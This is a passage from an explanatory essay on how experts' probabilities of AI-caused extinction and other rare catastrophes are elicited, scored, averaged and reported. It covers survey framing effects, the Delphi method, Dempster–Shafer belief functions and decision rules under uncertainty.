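FRI then went back to the same group with a new version of the questions that gave about ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from a lightning strike in their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to fill in the *X* in "1 in *X*".

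| Median forecast for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

FRI changed two things at once, and either could be responsible. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where the numbers tend to be between 5% and 95%, and they hear lottery odds as "1 in *X*". Schneider and colleagues report that some readers misjudge "1 in *X*" figures, so a few respondents may not have meant what they wrote.

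The examples might matter more than the format. People can use them to understand how rare a one-in-a-million event is, but also to guess what kind of answer the researchers expect. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. They seem to have used the list as a rating scale and given AI extinction the lowest rating. This shows that the examples affect the answers, but it doesn't show how much of the 750,000-fold change they caused.

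Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in "1 in *X*", and one group in each pair would see the examples. A reader of FRI's announcement proposed a similar test with two groups. One would see the rare examples written as percentages, and the other would see "1 in *X*" with only common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

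It is also unclear whether experts would change their answers as much as the public did. As of September 2024, FRI had not tried the second version on experts or superforecasters. One FRI employee expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be very large. If the superforecasters' 0.38% fell by a factor of only 1,000, it would become about 1 in 260,000.

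Nobody appears to have published a replication with experts yet. In late 2025, an author of FRI's newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, said that the panel was testing how question framing affects answers and would publish the results. The comment is under the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

Researchers can test which version gives better answers by asking about risks whose size they know, though they can't test this for extinction. Karger tried this on Rodriguez, who first put the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting at less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the answer as about 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised the estimate and made it much more accurate, so examples of rare events don't always push people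 towards tiny numbers. Pavel Atanasov, one of Karger's collaborators, is running a large experiment of this kind, and some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers among the first few hundred people.

For now, it is sensible to conclude that neither of the public's figures means much. Many respondents probably thought that extinction was very unlikely and wrote a number that looked very unlikely in the format they were given. Lina Khan did something similar when she was chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she wanted to be optimistic and said "maybe like 15%".

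### Sharing 100 points among five classes

In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 214 of them completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

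For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five classes of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic" safety measures. The table shows the average percentage of points they gave to the catastrophic class for the five risks with the highest overall severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
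|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | at least 5% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even with safety measures, none was below 5%.

These figures are far higher than the tournament's, partly because "catastrophic" covers much more. A risk qualified if it caused over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or, in the definitions that MIT FutureTech published with the results, a "global breakdown of truth and trust". The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. At that rate, five years of losses would exceed $50 billion, so a 10% chance of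 $100 billion is not outlandish. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* nevertheless opens with a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire the ability to make dangerous weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". The article gives the full definition further down, but many readers will remember the figure as the chance of millions of deaths.

The form itself may also have raised the figures. An expert with no idea how to divide 100 points among five classes might start with 20 in each and adjust from there. Psychologists call the general effect *partition dependence*, because the answers depend on how the researcher has divided up the possibilities. Suppose an expert privately thinks that a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, but the form pulls their answer a quarter of the way towards an even split. They would then give it

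0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.1%

which is 50 times what they believe. If everyone did this, every risk would end up at 5% or more, however small it was, and all 24 risks did.

The pull toward an even split can't explain all the results. The experts gave some risks much higher probabilities than others, and they cut competition from 16.6% to 7% when they imagined safety measures, so they were clearly thinking about the risks themselves. Using five classes may be better than asking a yes-or-no question, where an even split would be 50%. But the effect of the pull depends on how many of the classes describe extreme outcomes. If the researchers had divided "catastrophic" into two classes at 100 million deaths, an even split would have given the two together 33%.

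The researchers gave everyone the same five classes, so they can't tell how large the effect was. The closest evidence from another elicitation is old and only loosely comparable. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), cancer specialists marked several probabilities on a single line and seemed to space the marks partly for appearance. The researchers could test the Delphi form directly by giving half the experts different classes, or by asking about catastrophe alone.

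Readers also shouldn't combine the estimates for the 18 risks. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). But several categories overlap, and a single event could count under many of them. If the risks all happened together or not at all, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined figure and warn against inferring it.

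### Are the forecasts any use to governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on forecasts of AI extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways: with past cases, with a theory, or with their own judgement. They reject every set of past cases for AI, and they think there is no adequate theory. For example, some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need from comparisons with the brain, but these estimates don't show whether people would lose control of it.

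The remaining source of estimates is people's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave and concluded that the reasons were the same kind of speculation anyone might offer. The estimates also varied enormously. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart.

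They also suspect that the forecasts are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The tournament gives some support for this. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people are concerned about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader commented on FRI's announcement that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusual.

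But selection can work in both directions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety arguments were the least worried. They may be less worried because they haven't heard the arguments, or may have ignored the arguments because they weren't worried.

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 suggests that hearing the arguments changes people's estimates, at least among newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked 89 people for the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment, before and after a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered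 it. One evening can't have given the newcomers much evidence, so their estimates may have depended more on what they had just heard than on the actual risk from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented under their essay that because the risk is uncertain, policies should also help if it is high. The reader added that Narayanan and Kapoor make a confident claim about existential risk themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

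Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the restriction. The law works that way for most products, but a company that makes nuclear reactors or airliners has to show that its design is safe before anyone can use it. Better forecasts would not settle the underlying disagreement, which is about whether AI is more like most products or more like reactors and airliners.

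Karger replies, more practically, that politicians who discuss AI risk already assume it is either large enough to matter or too small to bother with. Karger thinks it is better to have explicit numbers that others can criticise. People whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold might still agree about what to do, for instance that AI companies should be liable for harm.

Some evidence suggests that experts can forecast further ahead than the tournament has yet tested. *Long range subjective probability* examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Nuclear proliferation is rare, but it has happened several times, so these forecasters had precedents that AI forecasters lack.

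### Can anyone detect an exaggerated tail risk?

Forecasters can usually show their skill through a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is impossible for *tail risks*, the risks of very rare events, because a forecaster who greatly exaggerates them will score almost as well as one who doesn't. If so, no track record could show whether to believe a forecaster who says 1% or one who says one in a million.

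They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a figure below a floor ε of 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They ask how many events the two would have to forecast before F had a 95% chance of the better score.

The number of questions needed to detect the exaggeration depends on the scoring rule. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. With this rule, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it takes on the order of 1/ε^4 questions, or 100 million. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). With this rule, they get 1/ε^6, or a trillion. They conclude that the exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

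These huge numbers come from assuming that F and G answer *different* questions. Each forecaster's score then depends mostly on luck, which makes F's tiny advantage hard to detect. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, so nearly all the luck cancels out.

The calculation for shared questions is short. F's average advantage in logarithmic score is about ε²/4 per question, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. After *N* questions, F's expected lead is therefore N × ε²/4, with a standard deviation of √(N × ε²/4). For a 95% chance of being ahead, the lead has to be *z* = 1.645 standard deviations:

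N × ε²/4 = z × √(N × ε²/4)

N = 4z²/ε² ≈ 108,000

That is about a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. For the Brier score, the same method gives 3z²/ε², or about 81,000 questions instead of a trillion.

A tournament of 108,000 questions would be far larger than any held so far, but F and G would give the same answer to 99% of the questions, so those wouldn't help distinguish the two. A tournament that used only events with true probabilities below 1% would need about 1,100 questions. About five of the events would happen, as F would predict, while G would predict 11.

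Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 299 independent events a 1% probability, another gives each a probability of one in a million, and none of the events happens. If the first forecaster were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events. The calculation is the same as for the 299 harmless answers from an AI model in the previous section.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that nobody can detect such errors, but they are right about the usual tournaments, which ask few questions about rare events and give those questions little influence on the score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) makes the related complaint that Brier scores overemphasize questions with a high base rate. Compared with giving the true probability, giving 1% to a one-in-a-million event loses an average of 0.0001 points. Giving 60%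 to an event with a 70% chance loses 0.01, a hundred times as much, though most people would consider it a smaller mistake.

A special tournament could show which forecasters understand small probabilities, but it still couldn't show who is right about AI. It would need hundreds of independent rare events that resolve within a few years, such as particular kinds of accident. Smaller probabilities would require more events. Telling a forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 from one who says 1 in a million would take about 30,000.

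Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push forecasters to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster should go with the higher end of their range. In a footnote, they explain that the best answer is the mean of the range. Someone who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be right should say about 0.5%. That is near the top of the range, but it isn't an exaggeration, because about 0.5% of such events will happen if the forecaster has judged their own uncertainty correctly.

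When nobody will live to check a forecast, FRI and others reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In the tournament, the participants who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. They may have been better judges, but people often assume that others think as they do, which helps anyone whose own forecast is close to the median. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once a median is published, later forecasters can just copy it.

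Such questions can also confuse the people who report the results. FRI asked its expert panel what share of the panel's members would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030. The average answer for "rapid" progress was 23%, and FRI at first reported this as a 23% *probability* of rapid progress. The forum post on the panel explains the mistake using the example of a volcano. Someone who is 51% sure that the volcano will erupt by 2050 might predict that 100% of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted. FRI corrected the report in December 2025.

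### Averaging forecasts that are far apart

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and another at one in a million. The ordinary average, or *arithmetic mean*, of the two estimates is 5%. The *geometric mean*, which is the square root of their product, is about 1 in 3,000. The arithmetic mean is about 160 times larger.

Each method suits a different kind of disagreement. If one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, the chance of catastrophe is half of 10% plus half of one in a million, so the arithmetic mean is correct. The geometric mean is better if both experts are estimating the same thing and each is wrong by some random factor, as two engineers might be about how often a valve fails. The *Reactor Safety Study* wrongly used the geometric mean for control rods that might or might not fail together, which is a disagreement of the first kind.

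The dispute about AI looks more like the first kind, since the two sides have different views of how the world works and more discussion doesn't bring them together. That favours the arithmetic mean, but it is very sensitive to who is asked. If 99 people say one in a million and one says 50%, the arithmetic mean is 0.5%, and nearly all of it comes from one person. The geometric mean is instead sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero.

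Both problems arise in the tournament's data. Seven of the 163 people who estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 answered exactly zero. If we exclude them and convert each remaining forecast to a yearly risk, the arithmetic mean is 0.12%, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. The choice of average changes the answer by up to a factor of 22, which is more than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

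FRI reports medians, which a few extreme answers can't distort. In the 2025 check, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But the check covered short-term questions, and for a catastrophe the median can hide the fact that many people think the risk is high. If 51 people say one in a million and 49 say 20%, the median is one in a million. Publishing the whole spread of answers, or at least a range, is more informative.

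### Giving more weight to better judges

Analysts can test the experts first instead of treating them all equally. Roger Cooke's 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty* describes the best-known way to do this. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer *seed questions*, whose answers the analysts know or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

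If an expert's ranges are accurate, about one of the true answers to 20 seed questions should be below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. A statistical test gives the expert a *calibration score*, which is the chance that someone with accurate ranges would do at least as badly by luck. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores about 0.83, while an overconfident expert with 5 in each group scores about 0.0001.

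The analyst then multiplies each expert's calibration score by an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ranges, and uses the result as the expert's weight in an arithmetic average. Experts whose calibration is too poor may get no weight. Even if the overconfident expert's information score is three times as high, the first expert gets about 2,000 times the weight, so experts can't gain influence just by giving narrow ranges. Cooke's *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* cites uses of the method for volcanic eruptions on Montserrat and for World Health Organization estimates of disease from contaminated food.

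These problems have good seed questions. A volcanologist can estimate quantities from past eruptions, and doing that well takes much the same knowledge as judging the next one. For AI extinction, analysts could ask about next year's benchmark scores, spending on chips or the number of cyberattacks. But the tournament found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about extinction, so weighting the participants by their accuracy would probably have favoured neither side.

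The method also works best for quantities, such as tonnes of ash, where the truth can fall inside or outside a range. Extinction either happens or doesn't. An analyst could ask for a range for its probability, but nobody could ever check whether the true value was inside it.

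## Ranges, degrees of belief and ratings of the evidence

Giving a range for the probability of extinction can be more honest than giving a single number, because it shows how little the forecaster knows, even though nobody can check the range. Risk analysts have devised several formats for reporting both how likely an event is and how little is known about it. The more mathematical ones replace the probability with a pair of limits, or with separate scores for the evidence for and against the event. The simplest adds a rating, such as "low confidence", to an ordinary estimate. These formats are hard to use for making decisions.

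### Intervals and probability boxes

A *probability interval* is a lower and an upper limit on a probability. An engineer who puts a valve's probability of failure at 0.3% to 3% claims only that the true figure is within that range, not that the middle is more likely than the ends. To multiply two intervals, the engineer multiplies the lower limits and the upper limits separately.

Intervals widen quickly when several inputs are uncertain. The pressure vessel in the section on process safety had an estimated accident frequency of 1 in a million a year. If each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the interval runs from 1 in 81 million to about 1 in 12,000. If the engineer instead treated the errors as random and independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would be roughly 1 in 9 million to 1 in 110,000. The first range is wider because it allows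 for all four errors going the same way.

Intervals can also cover ignorance about whether failures are linked. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, explain limits that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet published in 1935. If two events have probabilities *a* and *b*, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both happen) ≤ min(a, b)

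Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands could therefore fail together once in 100 demands, or never. If the engineer is sure that one failure can't make the other less likely, the lower limit rises to 1 in 10,000, but the upper limit remains 1 in 100. The chance that *at least one* safeguard fails is between 1% and 2%, however the failures are linked. Not knowing the link therefore has little effect on estimates of how often at least one safeguard fails, but it leaves at least a hundredfold range in estimates of how often both fail together.

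For a quantity such as a death toll, analysts can use a *probability box*. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) defines this as a pair of curves with the unknown true curve somewhere between them. For example, the chance of at least 1,000 deaths might be between 1% and 5%, and the chance of at least a million between 0.001% and 0.5%. An F–N curve for a chemical plant would become two curves, which would be far apart where the engineers know little.

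A range can be too wide to guide a choice. An article in Lawfare argues that people can estimate the risk of extinction from AI by multiplying the probabilities that somebody develops AI more capable than humans, that the AI doesn't share human goals, and that a displaced species dies out. Suppose an analyst gives these steps 50–90%, 5–50% and 1–50%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The product runs from 0.025% to 22.5%, a 900-fold range. The width comes from the analyst's uncertainty about each step, not from a fault in the method.

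Some of a range's width, however, is an artefact of how the formula is written. The chance that at least one of two independent events happens is *a* + *b* − *ab*. If *a* and *b* are both between 20% and 80%, putting the limits into this formula one term at a time gives −24% to 156%, because each unknown appears twice and can be given a different value each time. The equivalent formula 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) uses each unknown only once and gives 36% to 96%.

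### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Suppose a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses a man of murder. There is an 80% chance that the testimony establishes his guilt. In the other 20% of cases it is worthless, which doesn't make it evidence of innocence. *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, therefore gives a weight of 0.8 to "guilty" and 0.2 to "guilty or innocent".

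More generally, an analyst divides a total weight of 1 among *sets* of outcomes. The Belief in an outcome is the total weight on sets that contain only that outcome, and its Plausibility is the total weight on all sets that include it. The man's guilt has a Belief of 0.8 and a Plausibility of 1. His innocence has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 0.2.

Lohn proposed using this theory for AI risk in a May 2026 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Each expert's view is written as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three add up to 1. The Belief in a catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. For Lohn's die with three hidden faces, described in the first section, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

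An ordinary forecast can fit more than one triplet. An expert who says "20%" might mean [0.2, 0, 0.8], with some evidence for catastrophe and none against, or [0.2, 0.8, 0], with no ignorance. An analyst who considers the second expert only 30% reliable can multiply C and N by 0.3 and count the rest as ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

This choice matters a great deal when analysts combine experts. Lohn's example has one expert at 15% and another at 20%. If neither admits any ignorance, the analyst multiplies their weights:

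- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

*Dempster's rule* discards the contradictory part and divides the other parts by 0.71 so that they add up to 1 again. *Yager's rule* counts the contradictory part as ignorance.

| What the other 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
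|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, a kind of geometric average. With 30% reliability, it gives a Belief of 5.2% and a Plausibility of 75%.

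The same two forecasts can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, and Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming. The 4.2% looks especially odd because it is lower than either expert's figure. Dempster's rule here gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem for someone whose estimate was 50% before hearing either forecast. For that person, a forecast of 15% is evidence against catastrophe, and two independent forecasts like it are stronger evidence than one. But for someone who started at 1%, an expert at 15% must have found strong evidence *for* catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem combines the two forecasts into about 81%.

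### Turning ignorance back into a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with the formula

p = C / (C + N)

which ignores I altogether. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%, although the first expert claims to know everything relevant and the second almost nothing. Lohn's point is that a policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell these experts apart, which is true and important. But the second conversion is doubtful.

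Cuzzolin (2022), in *The intersection probability*, reviews several ways to convert such weights. The table applies three of them to the second triplet.

| Conversion | Formula | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised Belief, the one Lohn uses | C / (C + N) | 25% |
| Even split of the ignorance | C + I/2 | 49.9% |
| Normalised Plausibility | (C + I) / (1 + I) | 49.95% |

Cuzzolin's own proposal gives the same answer as the even split when only two outcomes are possible. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance is effectively a prior of 50%. But someone who started at 50% and learned only what is in this triplet would end up at 49.95%, not 25%.

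Lohn's formula makes sense for the die if the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. By the same reasoning, the triplet describes a die with 1,000 faces, of which someone has seen one star and three blanks. A quarter is a reasonable guess for the share of stars if those four faces are a random sample, but arguments about AI are not a random sample. The formula also gives unreasonable results when there is little evidence. If an expert's triplet is [0.001, 0, 0.999], meaning slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it, the formula gives a probability of 100%.

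This affects Lohn's argument that sceptics and concerned experts whose probabilities differ 250-fold could have exactly the same Belief in catastrophe. In Lohn's example, the sceptics have [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned experts have [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which the formula converts to 0.1% and 25%. Splitting the uncertainty evenly instead gives 25% and 50%, a twofold difference.

The groups could still share a Belief of 0.0005 under an even split, but the sceptics would need a triplet of [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] to reach 0.1%. They would have to be nearly certain that no catastrophe will happen, instead of half ignorant. Lohn presents equal Belief only as a mathematical possibility, and infers from the two groups' arguments that their Beliefs probably differ.

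The even split has a serious weakness, because its answer depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes, as with the five classes of harm on the Delphi form. Listing three kinds of catastrophe instead of one would raise the 49.9% to about 75%. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reports a proof that redividing the outcomes can move such results from the lower limit to the upper one. Any conversion to a single probability has to add an assumption that the evidence doesn't supply. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) calls the even split ironic, since people adopted belief functions mainly to avoid ad hoc assumptions of this kind.

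*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can fully list the relevant events for the most advanced AI systems. It proposes that analysts alternate between inventing detailed catastrophe scenarios and estimating their losses and probabilities.

### Pearl's objections and the paradoxes

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of belief functions, as saying that they "offer a rich language" for describing evidence. In the next sentence of *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), Pearl adds that the available methods for combining evidence can't make use of this richness.

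One of Pearl's examples shows that the gap between Belief and Plausibility, which Lohn attributes to ignorance, can vanish while the ignorance remains. A court will find one of three prisoners guilty, and each has a chance of 1/3. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would have chosen. Ordinary probability therefore puts the first prisoner's chance of being guilty anywhere between 0 and 1/2, depending on how the jailer chooses. Dempster's rule nevertheless gives exactly 1/2 for both Belief and Plausibility.

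The rule also gives 1/2 if the jailer names the third prisoner. The first prisoner's Belief in his own guilt would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he heard, so he would have as much reason to raise it before asking.

Pearl's second story shows why. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%. His *Belief* that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails proves that he wins while the filling is unknown. If Mary tells him the filling, his Belief rises to 50%, whichever filling it is. Someone who bet according to Belief would therefore pay to learn the filling, even though knowing it doesn't change the chance of winning. Pearl argues that Belief measures the chance that the evidence *proves* something, whereas a mechanic deciding whether to replace a part wants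 to know the chance that it is faulty.

Belief functions also can't represent some ordinary kinds of ignorance. If someone knows that two events each have a 50% chance but not whether they are linked, no set of weights matches that knowledge. Engineers often know how likely each safeguard is to fail but not whether the failures are linked, a case that Fréchet's limits handle easily.

A published reply, *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, accepts that Pearl's argument is correct under its assumptions but questions whether the numbers always need a meaning independent of the process that produced them. That may be a fair defence for a computer program with one narrow task, but it is less convincing for a figure that a government will quote without explaining how it was produced.

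Strong disagreement between sources can also produce paradoxical results, for which Lohn refers readers to Lotfi Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Dempster's rule discards everything on which they disagree, which makes the tumour certain. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.01% and assigns the rest to ignorance.

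The paradox depends on each doctor completely ruling out the other's main diagnosis, which amounts to claiming to be infallible. If the analyst treats each doctor as 99% reliable, Dempster's rule gives the tumour about 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion 49% each. Allowing for a small chance of error changes the answer greatly, as it did for the safety of particle colliders.

Most of these objections concern combining or updating the numbers, so they don't count against Lohn's practical advice that policymakers should keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. The answers are useful even if nobody puts them into a formula. Plausibility needs careful wording, though. With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], catastrophe is 99.7% plausible, which sounds like a prediction unless the reader also learns that the absence of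 a catastrophe is 99.9% plausible.

### Rating the evidence

An analyst can also keep the probability unchanged and rate the evidence behind it. The forum post *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that a stated chance of a bridge collapsing differs in structure from someone's 15% estimate for AI doom. A rating is a simple way to show this difference.

Besides its likelihood words, the IPCC gives many of its findings a *confidence level*. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high, then chooses one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". In the 2007 report the levels had numbers, so "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct. The IPCC dropped the numbers in 2010 because they made confidence look like a second likelihood scale.

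The IPCC's 2021 report uses both a range and a confidence rating to describe an unprecedented rise in sea level. With very high emissions, it gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It adds, with low confidence, that scientists can't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because they understand so little about how ice sheets might collapse. This warns coastal planners about the larger rise without inventing a probability for it, but planners who need a probability still have to guess.

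Readers can easily confuse confidence with likelihood. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" contains the word "high", but it describes a low risk. The US intelligence directive on analytic standards therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence.

Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, wants every probability to come with a rating of the *strength of knowledge* behind it. In 2009 Roger Flage and Aven proposed that knowledge is weak if any of these is true:

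- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
- Reliable data is missing.
- Experts disagree.
- Nobody understands the process well enough to model it.

Knowledge is strong only if the opposite of all four conditions is true, and moderate in between. By this test, we have fairly strong knowledge about the frequency of large asteroid impacts and weak knowledge about the probability that AI causes human extinction. The list also shows what would have to change to improve the rating.

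Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz set out their fuller notation, NUSAP, in a 1990 book. The letters stand for *numeral*, *unit*, *spread*, *assessment* and *pedigree*. The first three are the usual parts of a measurement, such as "1 in 20,000", "per reactor-year" and "give or take a factor of five". The assessment is a judgement of how far to trust the figure, such as "optimistic". The pedigree scores where the number came from, on scales of 0 to 4. For data, 4 means experiments, 1 an educated guess and 0 an uneducated guess. For agreement among colleagues, 4 means that "all but cranks" agree and 2 means that there are competing schools of thought.

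A pedigree can show that similar numbers rest on different evidence. NASA's 1998 estimate of the probability of losing a Space Shuttle on one flight was 0.43%, and the superforecasters' estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The Shuttle's engineers had test and flight records, which might score 3 for data, while the superforecasters' estimate would probably score 1 for data and 2 for agreement.

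But a good pedigree doesn't guarantee an accurate number, and the Shuttle's actual loss rate was more than three times that estimate. A bad pedigree also doesn't show how far off a figure might be. "One in a million, weak knowledge" could mean a true risk of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100. A rating is most useful next to a range, which shows how far the number might move, while the rating shows why.

### Deciding with a range

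A government that receives a range still has to accept or reject each proposal. Bayesians argue that it therefore needs a single probability, and that it is using one even if it doesn't say so. Suppose a catastrophe would cost £1,000 billion, and its probability is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. A basic safeguard costs £0.5 billion and removes 80% of the risk. An advanced one costs £4 billion and removes 99%. The table gives the expected total cost of each option, including the safeguard, at the two ends of the range.

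| Option | At 1 in 100,000 | At 1 in 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | £0.01 billion | £10 billion | £7.5 billion |
| Basic safeguard | £0.5 billion | £2.5 billion | £0.5 billion |
| Advanced safeguard | £4.0 billion | £4.1 billion | £4.0 billion |

The basic safeguard is worth buying if the probability is above about 1 in 1,600. A government that declines to buy it is acting as if the probability were lower, whatever its official range. The decision can also depend on how the government picks one number from the range. The arithmetic mean of the two ends is about 1 in 200, which favours buying the safeguard, but the geometric mean is about 1 in 3,200, which favours doing nothing.

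The philosopher Adam Elga gave another argument for single numbers in 2010. Suppose someone thinks an event has a probability between 10% and 80%. One bet pays them $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs them $10 if it does. A second bet pays them $15 if the event happens and costs them $10 if it doesn't. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, but each has a negative expected value at one end of the range, so a cautious person might decline both. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one. Defenders of ranges reply that a sensible person would consider the two bets together.

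Decision theorists have also devised rules that use the whole range, and Denœux reviews many of them. *Maximin* selects the option with the best worst case. In *minimax regret*, an option's regret at a given probability is how much more it costs than the best option at that probability, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Both rules select the basic safeguard. A government that wanted an expected cost below £3 billion at every probability in the range would also choose it, because no other option meets that limit.

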